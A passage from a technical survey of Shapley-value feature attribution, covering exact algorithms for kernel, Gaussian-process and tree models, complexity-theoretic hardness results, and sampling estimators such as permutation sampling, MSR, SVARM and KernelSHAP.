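The published running times are harder to reconcile. In the stability test, PKeX-Shapley took 2.65 seconds per explanation with 1,000 features and 450 training points. In the later QuadraSHAP paper, which shares three authors with the PKeX-Shapley paper, it took 79.4 seconds, also with 1,000 features but with 800 training points. The larger training set explains less than a factor of two, so the rest of the difference presumably comes from hardware or implementation.

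That paper also compared PKeX-Shapley with QuadraSHAP, which computes Shapley values of the same game by quadrature. These are median times per input on the same processor, at a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ for QuadraSHAP:

| Features | PKeX-Shapley | QuadraSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.17 s | 0.002 s |
| 500 | 17.5 s | 0.038 s |
| 1,000 | 79.4 s | 0.055 s |
| 2,000 | over 300 s | 0.12 s |
| 5,000 | over 300 s | 0.30 s |

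QuadraSHAP needed only five or six nodes, and its largest error was $3.4\times10^{-10}$. On text classifiers with 5,000 word features, it took 1.5 to 24 seconds per text, while PKeX-Shapley finished none of the 100 texts within five minutes. For large $d$, quadrature is the better way to compute Shapley values for this game, unless one needs results that do not depend on a tolerance.

### Is a factor of 1 a reasonable meaning for "absent"?

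PKeX-Shapley and RKHS-SHAP answer different questions, even when both do so exactly. These are the values and attributions for the input (1,0) in the two-feature example, with the two training points as background:

| Game | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 7.5 | 10.5 | 3 | 6 | 3 | −4.5 |
| Observational | 7.5 | 15 | 0 | 6 | 6.75 | −8.25 |
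| Factor of 1 | 12 | 14 | 4 | 6 | 2 | −8 |

The first two games start from 7.5, the average prediction. The third starts from $\sum_i\alpha_i=12$, which is not the prediction for any of the four possible inputs.

In most product kernels, including the RBF kernel, a factor of 1 is the highest possible similarity, so giving an absent feature this factor treats it as a perfect match with every training point at once, which no actual value of the feature could be. The interventional game fills in absent features from each background point in turn and compares the result with all the training points, whereas setting the factor to 1 amounts to comparing each training point only with itself on those features.

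This can put the starting point far from any prediction. For example, if a kernel machine fits a target of 1 at each of 100 training points, and the points are so far apart that the similarity between any two is almost zero, then every coefficient is about 1 and $v(\emptyset)$ is about 100. At a training point the prediction is 1, so the attributions add up to $-99$. The interventional attributions at the same point add up to 0, because the model predicts 1 at every point in the background data. The distortion is much smaller with a wider kernel. If all pairs have similarity 1/2, $v(\emptyset)$ is about 2.

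A second problem is that the game depends on how the model is written. In the example, doubling the factor of feature 1 and halving both coefficients leaves every prediction unchanged. But coalitions without feature 1 lose half their value, and the attributions change from $(2,-8)$ to $(6,-6)$. Path-dependent TreeSHAP has the same weakness, since its attributions can change when a tree is rearranged. For kernels, the convention that every factor equals 1 when the two feature values agree removes this ambiguity. But the attributions still depend on that convention, and it is hard to see why it should define what a feature's absence means.

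Mohammadi and colleagues call the factor of 1 "canonical" because it is the neutral element of multiplication and needs no background data. They also point out that it determines a unique decomposition of the model into one component for each set of features. That result comes from *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024), which proves that each rule for removing features from a model corresponds to exactly one additive decomposition. Filling in absent features from a fixed reference input also determines a unique decomposition, so uniqueness cannot justify choosing the factor of 1 over another rule.

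The quadrature method of Mohammadi and colleagues also gives exact interventional values for these models, so tractability does not require a factor of 1 either. The extra computation is proportional to the number of background points, which is often practical given the times above. The method does not work for observational values because their weights depend on the coalition through a matrix inverse, so the game does not split into products in this way.

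The best evidence for the factor of 1 is a test of how well it ranks features. Mohammadi and colleagues generated three datasets with 50 features, of which only the first 17 affected the target, and trained a support vector machine on each. They counted how many of the 17 were among each method's 17 highest-ranked features, averaging over 100 inputs. PKeX-Shapley matched or beat RKHS-SHAP and three other sampling-based methods on all three datasets, and the gap widened for the more complex targets. It took about 2 seconds per input, compared with about 30 for the others. But the other methods used at most 1,000 coalitions and a different game, so the test does not separate the effect of the removal rule from that of sampling error. A comparison with an exact interventional method would have removed the sampling error. The test also uses only the ranking of features, so it cannot show whether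 the attributions add up to a meaningful total.

The factor of 1 makes much more sense when explaining a statistical distance than when explaining a prediction. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how different two distributions are by the distance between their mean embeddings. Setting the factors of some features to 1 gives the MMD of the remaining features alone, which is zero when no features remain. This actually removes the absent features, so no background data are needed. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on two samples with 20 variables, ten of which had the same distribution in both samples. The ten that differed received positive attributions and the other ten negative ones, since adding a variable with the same distribution in both samples makes them look more alike. The same approach works for the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a kernel measure of how strongly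 the features and a target depend on each other.

### Attributions with a posterior distribution

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which any set of function values is jointly Gaussian. After training, its mean is a kernel machine, and its variance measures the uncertainty of each prediction. An attribution of the mean alone leaves out this uncertainty.

Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023), in *Explaining the Uncertain*, carry the uncertainty over to the attributions with an algorithm called GP-SHAP. They use the observational game and estimate each coalition's value by a weighted average of the function at the training points, $\sum_lw_lf(x^{(l)})$. Since $f$ is random, so are these values, and as weighted sums of jointly Gaussian quantities they are jointly Gaussian themselves. The Shapley values are weighted sums of the coalition values, so the same argument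 applies again. If the coalition values have mean $\mathbf m$ and covariance $\mathbf C$, and the matrix $\mathbf A$ turns coalition values into Shapley values, then

$$\phi\sim\mathcal N\bigl(\mathbf A\mathbf m,\;\mathbf A\mathbf C\mathbf A^\top\bigr).$$

The mean attributions are the Shapley values of the mean function, but the same relation does not hold for the variances. Suppose the coalitions $\emptyset$, {2} and {1,2} all have value 0 and {1} has a random value $\theta$ with variance 1. The attributions are $\theta/2$ and $-\theta/2$, each with variance 1/4. Treating the variance itself as a game would give 1/2 to feature 1 and $-1/2$ to feature 2, which is impossible because a variance cannot be negative.

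GP-SHAP needs a regression over coalitions, which adds sampling error when $d$ is large. The variant BayesGP-SHAP includes this error in the reported uncertainty. On California house prices, with eight features, Chau and colleagues found that the uncertainty from the model varied between features, while the uncertainty from sampling coalitions was the same for all of them. On the breast-cancer data, two measurements had mean attributions of similar size, but the model uncertainty was far larger for one of them. Neither method includes the error in the estimated weights $w_l$, so the intervals are probably too narrow when the conditional distributions are hard to estimate.

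For a special class of Gaussian processes, the mean and variance can both be computed exactly. In *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues (2025) use a model $f(x)=\sum_Tf_T(x_T)$, a sum of independent random functions, one for each set of features $T$. They adjust the kernel of each feature so that every component averages to zero over an assumed distribution of that feature. The value of a coalition is the sum of the components whose features all belong to it. As in the functional ANOVA decomposition of a fixed model, each $f_T(x_T)$ is a Möbius coefficient, which the Shapley value splits equally among the features in $T$.

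Removing a feature here drops the components that involve it, because they average to zero over that feature. If the features are independent and follow the assumed distributions, the resulting game matches both the interventional and the observational game. Setting a removed feature's factor to 1 in an ordinary product kernel has no such connection to the data.

The variance has a closed form too. Let $\tilde k_j$ be the adjusted kernel of feature $j$ and $\sigma_q^2$ the strength that the model assigns to interactions of order $q$. Let $\mathbf c_i$ contain the covariances between $\phi_i$ and the $n$ training targets before training, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of those targets. Then

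$$\operatorname{Var}(\phi_i)=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{\sigma_{|T|}^2}{|T|^2}\prod_{j\in T}\tilde k_j(x_j,x_j)\;-\;\mathbf c_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf c_i.$$

The first term is the variance before seeing any data, and the second is the reduction due to training. Because the components are independent before training, the first term is a single sum over sets instead of a double sum over pairs of sets. Grouping the sets by size turns this sum, and those in $\mathbf c_i$, into elementary symmetric polynomials. Ordinary product kernels lack this independence, so PKeX-Shapley can explain the mean of a Gaussian process but does not extend to the variance.

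On synthetic data with 500 points and 22 features, the algorithm took 0.62 seconds per input, while direct summation took over 2,600 seconds and computed only the means. At 25 features, direct summation did not finish within five hours, while the new algorithm took a few seconds even with 100 features. The PKeX-Shapley paper makes clear that the "quadratic time" in its title applies to one feature at a time, so computing all $d$ attributions takes on the order of $d^3$ steps. Sharing work between features with forward and backward passes should remove the extra factor of $d$.

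Mohammadi and colleagues illustrate the use of the variance with a model of the energy efficiency of 768 buildings. For one building, two features had similar mean attributions, but one had a much larger variance. Since the attributions are jointly Gaussian, one can sample them to estimate the probability that one feature matters more than another. The drawback is that kernels of this kind are more restrictive than general product kernels, and the PKeX-Shapley paper describes them as often harder to train.

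## Limits of exact computation

Each exact algorithm described so far computes Shapley values for one value function, and another value function can give different Shapley values for the same prediction. For some combinations of model and value function, no polynomial-time exact algorithm exists unless widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are false.

### Path-dependent values and the structure of the tree

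Take the two-feature tree from the discussion of TreeSHAP, with its 100 training points and the input (1,1). The observational game needs two conditional means. The 40 training points with $x_1=1$ have an average prediction of 8, and the 45 points with $x_2=1$ have an average prediction of 6.67. The empty coalition is worth 3.2 and the full coalition 10 in every version of the game, so the versions differ only in the single-feature coalitions:

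| Game | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | 8 | 6.67 | 4.07 | 2.73 |
| Interventional | 5.6 | 4 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Path-dependent, $x_1$ at the root | 8 | 4 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| Path-dependent, $x_2$ at the root | 5.6 | 6.67 | 2.87 | 3.93 |

In each tree, the root feature's coalition value in the path-dependent game is the same as in the observational game, while the other feature's is the same as in the interventional game. This is because only the proportions below the root are conditional on another feature.

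With two features, their attributions differ by exactly $v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})$. Conditioning raises both coalition values by similar amounts, 2.4 and 2.67, so the increases nearly cancel in this difference and the observational and interventional attributions are close. The path-dependent game includes only one of the two increases, so its attributions fall well outside the range between the other two.

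*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* shows that the path-dependent game does not estimate either of the other games even on very large datasets, although it agrees with the interventional game if the features are independent. The tree also lacks some of the information needed to compute the interventional game, such as how many of the 60 points in the original tree's leaf for $x_1=0$ have $x_2=1$.

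The same paper constructs a case in which the choice between two trees is almost arbitrary. The function equals 2.03 on the bottom half of a square, 1 on the top left quarter and 2 on the top right. One tree splits the square into top and bottom first, and the other into left and right. Both first splits reduce the variance by nearly the same amount, so a small change in the training data could decide which tree the learning algorithm builds. For inputs in the top left quarter, which make up 27% of the data, the path-dependent attributions to horizontal and vertical position are (−0.490, −0.250) with the first tree and (−0.287, −0.453) with the second, so the feature with the larger attribution changes. The interventional attributions are (−0.395, −0.345) with both. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, so a reversal like this in a credit model could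 change the reasons an applicant is given.

Some trees do store all the information needed for the interventional game. The boosting library CatBoost uses the same test at every node on a level, so the leaves form a regular grid with a training count for each cell. From these counts, the paper derives a formula for interventional values that uses the whole training set as background. Tabulating the values for all leaves takes on the order of $6^D$ steps for a tree of depth $D$, or about 47,000 at depth 6 and 60 million at depth 10. After that, explaining a prediction only requires looking up one leaf in each tree.

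### True to the model or true to the data

Rearranging a tree changes neither its observational nor its interventional values, but researchers disagree about which to use. Sarpong and Commey summarise the two main positions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost every purpose, because observational values confuse association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer observational values for risk management, because the interventional game evaluates the model on combinations of features that never occur, which can produce implausibly large attributions when features are highly correlated.

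Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the purpose. One of their examples is the linear model $f(x)=x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ with standard normal features and the input (1,1,1). The interventional values are (1, 2, 3). If features 2 and 3 have correlation $\rho$, the observational values are $(1,\;2+\rho/2,\;3-\rho/2)$. Knowing one of the two correlated features gives information about the other, so they share credit, equally in the limit as $\rho$ approaches 1.

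For the "true to the model" case, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them with their averages in that order, and measured the fall in the predicted log-odds of default. The interventional ranking lowered the log-odds much faster. This result was guaranteed because, for a linear score, a feature's interventional value is exactly the change caused by setting that feature to its average. It is also weak evidence of what a real applicant could do, because people can rarely change one feature without changing the ones correlated with it.

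The "true to the data" case used gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients. The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, plus noise, and fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Ranking genes by observational values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. This is better evidence, because the right answer was known and did not follow from the definition. But interventional values also did better when the researchers replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. For someone who wants to learn about the world, changing the model may therefore work as well as changing the value function.

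Observational Shapley values depend on which features the analyst includes in the explanation, even features the model does not use. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received observational credit and the other features lost some. This can help reveal that a model relies on proxies for a sensitive feature that its designers left out, but it is awkward when the aim is to explain the model itself. Interventional values seem the better default for that purpose, as long as the model behaves sensibly on unusual combinations of inputs.

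Interventional values are also easier to compute. For a linear model with normally distributed features, Chen and colleagues compute observational values with a matrix inversion for each of the $2^d$ coalitions. The result does not depend on the input, so it can be reused for every prediction, but the number of inversions still grows exponentially with $d$. The interventional values of the same model take one multiplication per feature.

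### Shapley values and expected outputs

If the features are independent, the two games are the same. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck et al., 2021) proves that in this case computing a model's Shapley values is as hard as computing its expected output, up to polynomial factors.

One direction follows from efficiency. The Shapley values sum to $f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, so an algorithm that finds them also finds the expected output.

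For the other direction, suppose each feature is present independently with probability $t$. A present feature takes its value from $x$, and an absent one takes a random value from its own distribution. The input's features are still independent, but the values in $x$ are more likely than before. The average of $v$ over these random coalitions is therefore the expected output of the same model under a different independent distribution. The difference between this average with feature $i$ always present and with it always absent is Owen's integrand for feature $i$, a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $d-1$. Its integral from 0 to 1 is $\phi_i$.

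Each Shapley value can thus be computed from a limited number of expected outputs. Van den Broeck and colleagues use $d$ different values of $t$ and solve a linear system for the total value of the coalitions of each size. Gauss-Legendre quadrature needs only $\lceil d/2\rceil$ values of $t$ and avoids this system, whose Vandermonde matrix is badly conditioned.

Suppose the two features of the worked tree were independent, with $x_1=1$ for 40% of inputs and $x_2=1$ for 45%. Then the single value $t=1/2$ is enough. Feature 2 equals 1 with probability $0.5+0.5\times0.45=0.725$, so the expected output is $0.725\times10+0.275\times2=7.8$ if $x_1=1$, and 0 if $x_1=0$. Making feature 1 present raises the probability that $x_1=1$ from 0.4 to 1, so $\phi_1=0.6\times7.8=4.68$.

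The theorem reduces computing Shapley values to computing a model's expected output. For a linear model, this requires only the mean of each feature. For a tree, it is a sum over leaves, each contributing its value times the probabilities of the tests on its path. Both are easy to compute, and so is the expected output of a sum of trees. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) gives a direct polynomial-time algorithm for a larger class of yes-or-no classifiers, the deterministic and decomposable Boolean circuits, which include decision trees and binary decision diagrams.

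By contrast, exact computation is hard for logistic regression. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing the model's expected probability is #P-hard even if all binary inputs are equally likely. The proof uses the #P-hard problem of counting how many subsets of a list of whole numbers with total $2c$ add up to exactly $c$.

We can solve the puzzle with a logistic regression that has a binary feature with weight $mk_j$ for each number $k_j$, where $m$ is large, and an intercept of $-mc-m/2$. Each input selects a subset of the numbers. The output is almost 1 if the subset's sum exceeds $c$ and almost 0 otherwise, so we can calculate from the expected output how many subsets have sums above $c$. The complements of these subsets are the ones with sums below $c$, so there are equally many of them, and the remaining subsets are the solutions. With the numbers 1, 1 and 2, three of the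 eight subsets have a sum above 2 and three have a sum below it, which leaves two solutions.

Neural networks with sigmoid units include logistic regression as a special case, so the computation is at least as hard for them. But the hard versions of the puzzle need numbers with many digits, which real models may not have. If a logistic regression has 100 binary features and its weights are multiples of 0.01 between −10 and 10, its score can take at most about 100,000 values. Its distribution can be computed by adding one feature at a time, and the exact expected probability can be computed from that distribution.

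### Dependent features

With dependent features, Shapley values of the observational game can be hard to compute even if the model is trivial. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider a naive Bayes distribution, in which features 1 to $d-1$ are independent of one another given feature 0. The model is $f(x)=x_0$. Its interventional attributions are $x_0-\mathbb{E}[X_0]$ for feature 0 and zero for the rest. In the observational game, the value of a coalition $S$ without feature 0 is the probability that $X_0=1$ given $x_S$. By Bayes' rule, this is a logistic function of a sum with one term for each member of $S$. These coalition values are therefore the outputs of a logistic regression, and computing the Shapley values involves the same hard sum as in the previous proof. Even deciding whether the Shapley value of feature 0 exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard.

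Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that observational Shapley values remain #P-hard when the training data are used as the distribution, even for models that return a single feature, although any single average over the $n$ data points takes only one pass. The interventional game gives every data point weight $1/n$ in every coalition, whereas the observational game averages over only the points that match $x$ on $S$. Those points and their number change with $S$, so the observational game does not split into a short sum of product games. No correction to TreeSHAP can therefore make it compute exact observational values in polynomial time, unless #P-hard problems are easier than complexity theorists believe.

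Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, extend these results to a map of models, value functions and distributions. Their most general distributions are hidden Markov models, which generate the features one after another with probabilities that depend on an unobserved state. Independent features and fixed datasets are special cases. Part of the map looks like this:

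| Model | Value function | Independent features | Dataset | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision tree, regression tree ensemble | Interventional | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Same models | Observational | polynomial | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Tree ensemble that votes on a class | Interventional | #P-hard | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Same model | Observational | #P-hard | NP-hard | #P-hard |

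For the models in the first two rows, dependence between features makes exact Shapley values hard to compute in the observational game, but they remain easy to compute in the interventional game. For voting ensembles, changing the value function does not make exact computation easy.

### Sums of trees and votes of trees

Linearity lets TreeSHAP explain a regression ensemble one tree at a time. A majority vote applies a threshold to the sum of the trees, so linearity no longer applies. Marzouk and colleagues show how much this matters by turning a logical formula into a small ensemble.

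The proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all $m$ clauses of a formula, where each clause involves at most three variables. For each clause, the proof constructs a small tree that votes 1 if the clause is true and one additional feature equals 1. It also adds $m-1$ trees that always vote 0. A majority of the $2m-1$ trees votes 1 only if all $m$ clause trees do, which requires the assignment to satisfy the whole formula.

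The input to be explained is all ones and the reference is all zeros, so each coalition of the original features corresponds to one assignment. Adding the additional feature to a coalition changes the vote from 0 to 1 exactly when that assignment satisfies the formula. The Shapley value of the additional feature is therefore positive if the formula has a solution and zero if it has none. So even deciding whether an attribution is positive is NP-hard, although every tree tests at most four features and the game uses a single reference point.

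TreeSHAP could explain the ensemble directly if the ensemble's output were the number of votes instead of the winner. It can also directly explain a random forest that averages its trees' probabilities, or a boosted classifier's log-odds score. Converting that score into a probability makes exact computation hard again, at least for independent features, because logistic regression on binary features is already hard to explain exactly, and it is a boosted classifier whose trees each make one test.

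Exact Shapley values are also hard to compute for neural networks with a single reference point. Marzouk and colleagues show that a network can represent a weighted vote. Deciding whether a particular voter can never change the outcome is coNP-complete, and knowing that voter's Shapley value would be enough to decide it.

### Changing the scale of the output

Exact Shapley values are hard to compute for the probability that logistic regression predicts. Mohammadi and colleagues compute them for the odds instead, which is easy because the odds form a product game, but the results are not the Shapley values of the probability.

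Suppose the reference applicant has a 10% probability of default. Changing feature 1 to the applicant's value multiplies the odds by 81, and changing feature 2 divides them by 9. The probability of default is then 90% with the first change alone, 1.2% with the second alone and 50% with both. The three scales give these attributions:

| Scale | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ | Share of feature 1's effect that feature 2 offsets |
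|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 4.39 | −2.20 | 50% |
| Odds | 4.94 | −4.05 | 82% |
| Probability | 0.64 | −0.24 | 38% |

The odds scale gives great weight to coalitions in which the model is nearly certain, here the 90% prediction with odds of 9. Background points can have the same effect. If 99 of them have a probability of 50% and one has 99.9%, the average odds are about 11, which corresponds to a probability of 92%. The attributions then add up to the difference between the prediction's odds and a baseline that describes almost none of the background. Log-odds are less sensitive to such points and even easier to compute, so the odds scale is useful mainly when the odds themselves matter.

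### Products of matrices

Marzouk and colleagues obtained the polynomial-time entries in their map by converting each model into a weighted automaton, which reads the features one at a time and multiplies one matrix for each. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, extend the idea to tensor trains, which also compute their output as a chain of matrix products. The method generalises product games from numbers to matrices. Let feature $j$ contribute the matrix $A_j$ if it is present and $B_j$ if it is absent, and let $M_j(t)=(1-t)B_j+tA_j$. With fixed vectors $a$ and $b$ at the two ends of the chain,

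$$\phi_i=\int_0^1a^\top\Bigl(\prod_{j<i}M_j(t)\Bigr)(A_i-B_i)\Bigl(\prod_{j>i}M_j(t)\Bigr)b\;dt.$$

If the matrices have size $1\times1$, this is the formula for a product game. The integrand again has degree at most $d-1$, so quadrature with $\lceil d/2\rceil$ nodes is exact. Mohammadi and colleagues mention this extension of their method. The tensor-network paper uses larger matrices that also track the coalition size. Its result covers interventional values for any data distribution that is itself a tensor train, a class that includes hidden Markov models.

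A computer can multiply neighbouring matrices in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. With enough processors, the time therefore grows only as a power of $\log d$. Linear models, decision trees and regression tree ensembles all convert into tensor trains, so the same holds for them. Computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard for general tensor networks, which can connect their components in any pattern.

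The paper also examines binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all $+1$ or $-1$. Each neuron checks whether at least $R$ of its inputs have the right sign. The problem is hard even with a single hidden layer, but limiting the width helps because a tensor train that reads the inputs one at a time only has to keep a count for each neuron in a layer. Converting the network to a tensor train takes time proportional to $R^W$ for width $W$, times a polynomial in the other quantities. With $R=10$, the factor $R^W$ is 100,000 for five neurons per layer and $10^{50}$ for fifty, so the result makes exact computation practical only for very narrow networks.

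### Hardness and approximation

These hardness results all concern computing exact values in the worst case. Nobody has shown that a typical trained forest is as hard as one built from a 3-SAT formula, and any model with few enough features can still be handled by summing over all coalitions. Whether approximation is also hard depends on how accuracy is defined.

Arenas and colleagues study whether a randomised algorithm can approximate the Shapley value to within any chosen relative error, with high probability, in time polynomial in the size of the model and the inverse of that error. They prove that, under standard assumptions, no such algorithm exists for classifiers in disjunctive normal form, which accept an input if it meets at least one of a list of conditions. This holds even if each condition only requires one or two features to be present and all inputs are equally likely. However,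 an algorithm of this kind does exist for counting the inputs that such a classifier accepts. The Shapley value is harder to approximate because it is an average of differences, and close approximations of two large numbers may give a poor estimate of a small difference between them. Arenas and colleagues also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomised one, can always decide which of two features has the larger Shapley value.

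Computing the exact interventional Shapley values of neural networks is #P-hard. *Verified SHAP* (2026) instead derives provable bounds on these values.

Absolute error is much easier to control. If a model's output lies between 0 and 1, every marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, averaging a feature's contribution over about 74,000 random orders, each with a random background point, gives its interventional Shapley value to within 0.01 with at least 95% probability. This number does not depend on how many features there are or how complicated the model is, so it applies equally to a voting forest built from a 3-SAT formula. But it grows with the inverse square of the error. For a feature whose true attribution is $10^{-6}$, the same bound requires about $7\times10^{14}$ random orders for a relative error of 10%.

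## Sampling estimators and linear surrogates

Averaging marginal contributions over random orders works for any model but can require many model calls. With 100 features, the 74,000 orders that guarantee an error of at most 0.01 take about 7.4 million calls. Other estimators, including KernelSHAP, are designed to get more information from each call.

### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling, which Javier Castro, Daniel Gómez and Juan Tejada published in 2009 under the name ApproShapley, adds the features one at a time in a random order and records how much each one changes $v$. One order yields one marginal contribution for every feature. It costs $d-1$ new evaluations, since $v(\emptyset)$ and $v([d])$ are the same for every order. The three-feature game with Shapley values (6, 2, 1) has six possible orders:

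| Order | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Variance | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The contributions in each order sum to 9, so the estimates satisfy efficiency however few orders one samples.

Let $\sigma_i^2$ be the variance of feature $i$'s marginal contribution in a random order. A total of $m$ evaluations covers about $m/(d-1)$ orders, so the estimate for feature $i$ has variance $(d-1)\,\sigma_i^2/m$. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many evaluations. In the example, the variances of the three estimates add up to $2\times12/m=24/m$.

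If the game is linear, every $\sigma_i^2$ is zero and a single order gives the exact answer. The method's weakness is the factor $d-1$. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) point out in *PolySHAP* that each evaluation helps to estimate at most two Shapley values. In a random order, these are the values of the feature just added and the feature added next.

### Maximum sample reuse

An evaluation can serve every feature if one gives up on computing differences. Collecting the terms of the Shapley formula that involve $v(S)$ gives

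$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq[d]}c_i(S)\,v(S),\qquad c_i(S)=\begin{cases}\mu(|S|-1)&\text{if }i\in S,\\-\mu(|S|)&\text{if }i\notin S,\end{cases}$$

where $\mu(s)=s!\,(d-s-1)!/d!$ is the Shapley weight. Maximum sample reuse (MSR) draws coalitions $S_1,\dots,S_m$ with known probabilities $P(S)$ and estimates this sum by

$$\hat\phi_i=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\frac{c_i(S_j)}{P(S_j)}\,v(S_j).$$

Each evaluation counts positively for the features in the coalition and negatively for the others. In practice, one evaluates the empty and full coalitions separately and samples only the rest.

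The price is a larger variance. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, explain that MSR's variance depends on the squared values $v(S)^2$, while the variance of methods based on marginal contributions depends on squared differences between neighbouring coalitions, which are usually much smaller. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, derive the error exactly. The best way to sample is to choose a coalition size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/\sqrt{s(d-s)}$ and then a random coalition of that size. The expected squared error, summed over all features, is then

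$$\frac{d\,D\;\mathbb{E}[v(S)^2]-K}{m},\qquad D=\Bigl(\sum_{s=1}^{d-1}\frac1{\sqrt{s(d-s)}}\Bigr)^2,$$

where $K$ is the sum of the squared differences between the Shapley values and their average. For the three-feature game, $D=2$, $\mathbb{E}[v(S)^2]=68/6$ and $K=14$, so the error is $54/m$, more than twice that of permutation sampling. Adding 100 to every value of the game leaves the Shapley values and the error of permutation sampling unchanged, but raises the error of MSR to $62{,}854/m$.

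In this formula, $D$ is below $\pi^2$ for any number of features and about 8.1 for 100. Ignoring $K$, MSR's average squared error per feature with 100 features is then $8.1\,\mathbb{E}[v(S)^2]/m$, compared with $99\,\sigma_i^2/m$ for permutation sampling. MSR is better only if the standard deviation of a typical feature's marginal contribution is above about 29% of the root-mean-square value of the game. Few models with 100 features depend that strongly on each of them. In the benchmark of Fumagalli and colleagues, MSR's mean squared error on two problems with 60 features was 15 and 27 times that of permutation sampling.

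One remedy is to subtract a function with known Shapley values from $v$, so that the remaining values are smaller. While sampling, the Adalina algorithm fits a function whose Shapley values are zero, whereas Witter and colleagues subtract a whole surrogate.

*Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues, 2023) introduces another remedy, SVARM, which estimates the average value of coalitions with feature $i$ and the average value of coalitions without it, then subtracts the second from the first. Any constant in $v$ cancels. Stratified SVARM keeps a separate pair of averages for each feature and coalition size. This reduces the variance because coalitions of the same size tend to have similar values, but it requires storing about $2d^2$ averages.

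Kolpaczki and his co-authors prove that, for a given budget, the variance of each estimate grows with $\log d$, compared with $d$ for permutation sampling. This comparison assumes that $\sigma_i^2$ stays the same as $d$ grows, but in practice each feature usually contributes less when there are more features. In their tests on text, image and census models with 14 features each, a version of Stratified SVARM that never repeats a coalition was about as accurate as KernelSHAP.

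### KernelSHAP as a linear surrogate

KernelSHAP approximates the game by a linear function, which gives each feature a fixed amount $x_i$ whenever it is present. Over all coalitions, the problem is to minimise

$$\sum_{0<|S|<d}w(|S|)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}x_i\Bigr)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^dx_i=v([d])-v(\emptyset),$$

$$w(s)=\frac{1}{\binom ds\,s\,(d-s)}.$$

The solution is $x_i=\phi_i$, whether or not the game is linear. Abraham Charnes and three co-authors published an equivalent result in econometrics in 1988, and Lundberg and Lee arrived at it from LIME, an earlier explanation method that also fits a weighted linear model to perturbed inputs. LIME's weights are heuristic and do not produce Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee's weights are $d-1$ times those above, which does not change the solution. They are infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the fit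 must match the game exactly on those two, as the constraint requires.

In the three-feature game, $w(1)=w(2)=1/6$, so all six coalitions count equally. The amounts (6, 2, 1) give this fit:

| $S$ | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v(S)$ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Linear fit | 6 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Residual | −2 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −3 |

The fit is poor, with every residual negative, but no other amounts that sum to 9 fit better. The residuals of the coalitions that contain feature 1 sum to $-2-2-3=-7$, those for feature 2 to $-2-2-3=-7$, and those for feature 3 to $-1-3-3=-7$. If one of these sums were larger than another, moving a small amount from one feature to the other would reduce the squared error. Since they are equal, (6, 2, 1) minimizes the sum of squared residuals, which is 31. The amounts (7, 1, 1), for example, give 35.

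The weights work for every game because they treat all features alike. Once the total is fixed, the matrix in the regression is a multiple of the identity, and the solution has a closed form:

$$x_i=\frac{v([d])-v(\emptyset)}d+\sum_{\substack{S\ni i\\|S|<d}}w(|S|)\,(d-|S|)\,v(S)-\sum_{\substack{S\not\ni i\\|S|>0}}w(|S|)\,|S|\,v(S).$$

Since $w(s)(d-s)=\mu(s-1)$ and $w(s)\,s=\mu(s)$, this is the sum that MSR estimates. KernelSHAP and MSR therefore agree when they use all coalitions, and differ only in how they compute an estimate from a sample of them.

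### Regression on sampled coalitions

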